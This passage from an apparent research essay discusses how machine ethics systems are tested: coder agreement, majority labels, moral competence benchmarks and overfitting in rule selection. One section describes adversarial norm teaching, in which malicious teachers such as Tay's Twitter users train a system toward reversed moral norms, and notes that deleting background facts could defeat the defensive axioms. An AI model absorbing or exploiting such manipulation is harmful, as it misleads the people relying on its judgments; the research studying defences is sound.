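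Swapping the order of the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, since two neighbouring principles trading places counts as a change. But in one set, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst wrong to ranking it as the second-least bad. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that do reason first.

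### New places and other eyes

Test cases from the same batch as the training cases share that batch's peculiarities. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi Domain Morality Learning*, point out that collections of moral judgments differ in their topics and annotator instructions, and that a model trained on several collections simply pooled together may generalise badly. Testing a rule on another community's cases would show how well it applies beyond the cases it was learned from.

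Researchers could learn rules from the Italian verdicts up to a certain year and use them to predict later ones. A rule that neck pain is an illness, learned from the 2008 ruling, would have failed on the Bari judgment of 2022. A lawyer would then have reason to check the rule before relying on it, though the failure wouldn't show which court was right. New cases are also useful for testing language models, which may have read older test cases during training.

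The descriptions of cases need to be tested separately from the rule. Suppose two nurses code the same 50 refusals as fully autonomous or not, and agree on 40. If each codes 70% as fully autonomous, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so they reach about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Under MedEthEx's principle, the other ten patients could get opposite advice depending on which nurse coded the case, if enough harm or benefit is at stake. Running the rule on both nurses' descriptions would show how many patients get different advice.

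Agreement figures can look better than they are. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public to compare answers to moral questions. On average, 72% of raters chose the majority's option in one experiment and 73% in another. That is not much higher than the average majority of 61% to 64% that coin tosses would produce with roughly nine to twelve raters per comparison.

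### What a majority label hides

When people disagree about a case, researchers often keep only the majority's answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that pooled judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose three ethicists agree that a robot should notify the doctor if a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and some harm is at stake, and otherwise should not. They disagree only about the facts of one case.

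| | Not fully autonomous? | Some harm at stake? | Notify the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | yes | yes | yes |
| Second ethicist | yes | no | no |
| Third ethicist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict the rule that all three ethicists use. An ILP system given only the bottom row would have to reject that rule.

Pooling answers can also produce a consistent ranking when the separate sets show little order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, always with physical harm as the worst wrong. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

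Majority labels also hide whether dissenters were careless or disagreed on principle. Suppose five nurses label 100 cases and every vote is three to two. The dissenters may be making slips if they change from case to case, but if the same two nurses dissent every time, they are probably following a different rule. A researcher who keeps the individual labels can learn a rule for each nurse and see which duty the nurses rank differently.

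### Bad teachers and fixed axioms

Some teachers mislead a learner on purpose. Olson (2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that seemed to acquire unethical beliefs from people on Twitter. Olson argues that a system that learns only from the people around it has no basis for rejecting what they teach. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) therefore gave a norm learner five fixed axioms. Four forbid harming others, hindering their freedom, treating them unfairly and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

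The program collects testimony about each kind of act and normally adopts a norm once the evidence is strong enough. Before doing so, it tries to derive a verdict from the axioms and its background knowledge, and any verdict it finds overrides the testimony. For example, it can derive that kicking a dog harms the dog, that a dog is an agent and that harming an agent is impermissible. It then won't adopt the norm that kicking dogs is good, however many teachers testify to it.

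Olson and Forbus tested the program on 109 norms taken from psychological studies. In training, they reversed the evaluation of each norm, so that hitting people, for instance, became obligatory. The program was correct if it rejected the reversed moral norms but adopted the reversed conventions, such as a new rule about eating with one's fingers.

| Norms taught in reverse | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
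|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The one convention it got wrong concerned talking back to a teacher, which the program linked to harm.

The difference between prohibitions and obligations comes from the logic. A ban on harm covers every kind of harm, including kicking, but a duty to help doesn't make every kind of help obligatory, so the program can't derive a duty to share. A bad teacher could still teach it that people should not help someone who is injured. Even the perfect score on prohibitions is compatible with an error rate of about 10%, by the same calculation as for the 11 cases.

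*MORAL* (2022) describes a different defence, in which people's preferences determine how a system combines reward functions it already has. The researchers supplied 25 preferences that always favoured breaking more vases, yet the number of broken vases fell during training. They note that this protection holds only if every reward function already leads to safe behaviour.

Both defences depend on moral content that someone put in before the bad teaching began, and that content also needs to be justified. A program with the axiom that wives must obey their husbands would resist good teachers just as firmly. The experiment can't justify the five axioms, because they helped to define the right answers. When the psychological studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to fit the axioms.

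Olson and Forbus regard the axioms as universal and knowable without experience. They argued in an earlier paper, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), that moral norms need more than empirical support. They could add that every learner starts from something, and that a ban on harm is a better starting point than trust in whoever is teaching. That is a good reason to have some axioms, but these five still need a defence. If the defence is that they fit people's considered judgments, as Rawls would require, other considered judgments can count against them.

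Surgery is an obvious candidate. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their program can derive both that a surgeon must cut a patient and that she must not. They welcome the contradiction because it identifies a dilemma. But a well-meaning teacher couldn't resolve it by telling the program that surgery is permissible, since the axiom overrides testimony. The background knowledge also needs protection, because a malicious teacher who could delete the fact that a dog is an agent could get around the axioms without changing them.

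### Testing competence as well as verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether judgments were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Although 33 collected justifications, none investigated whether the justifications had led to the verdicts. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) prompted 12 models to reason from explicit values and ethical theories, but they too scored the verdicts against labels in the datasets.

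Snoswell and colleagues think that systems should usually not be tested against reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead assess whether a system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. People could predict and cooperate with such a system without agreeing on the moral truth. The proposal therefore mostly avoids using truth as the standard, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable. That is a moral judgment, even if people can make it more easily than they can agree on the best answer.

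In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They regard proof of competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to UAB, the university of one of the researchers. The term "competence" is disputed, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack it if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

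Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing what information is missing. They compared six language models with members of the public. On 12 published vignettes, no model did worse than the public at any of the five skills, and four did better at identifying features. On 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, three models did worse than the public at identifying features. The team estimated that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to a lay person's about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

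The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current models compare with an average person. The change between the two experiments is more informative, because it suggests that standard vignettes make the task easier by highlighting the details that matter. In ILP, a person picks out those details when coding the cases, so a high score for a learned rule is no evidence that the system could pick them out itself.

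*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet, and another language model checks which ones an answer satisfies. Zhu and Lazar argue that the resulting scores underrate the models. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, analyses by three leading models scored between 68% and 72%. When the models were asked to write lists of criteria themselves, their lists covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

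This is a good criticism of the benchmark, but writing lists may be too easy a test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose analyses scored only 53.5%, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points with its lists, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can cover nearly every point in a long list without deciding which points matter most. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into an answer, and a rule about priorities has to organise them.

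### Testing a rule that keeps changing

A test result applies only to the version of the rule that was tested. Revising the rule can change old verdicts, as in the example of the lie, so the designer has to rerun the stored cases after each revision. If an ethicist has come to reject an old verdict, its label will make the correct new verdict look like an error, so it helps to store the reasons for each verdict as well.

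Even a large collection may contain few cases for each priority. Seven duties form 21 pairs, so if 500 cases each involve one conflict and are spread evenly, there are about 24 for each pair. A rule that makes no errors on 24 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 12%.

Reusing the same cases weakens the test. A version with a 5% error rate has about a 4.9% chance of passing 59 cases without an error. If a designer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 97%. By the formula for choosing among rules, restoring 95% confidence takes (ln 20 + ln 20) / 0.05, or about 120 cases. Even that is enough only if the designer learns whether each version passed but not which cases it failed. Once she repairs the rule to handle a case it failed, that case becomes a training example and she needs a new test case.

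The same difficulty arises when rule priorities are learned from consequences. Suppose the care robot's two rules, respecting a refusal and notifying the doctor, each have a true success rate of 60%. The robot tries each rule 30 times and adopts the one with the better record. The adopted rule's recorded success rate will average about 65%, because the robot chose it partly on luck. If the robot chose among ten equally good rules, that average would be about 74%. The results used to set the priority can't also serve as an independent test of it, so the designer needs results from new patients, collected after the choice.

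Testing the rule on new patients corrects for luck but doesn't fix a poor measure of success. If the robot records results after only a week, testing more patients won't reveal later harm. The designer also needs different evidence, such as a longer follow-up or the patients' own views on the robot's reports to their doctor.
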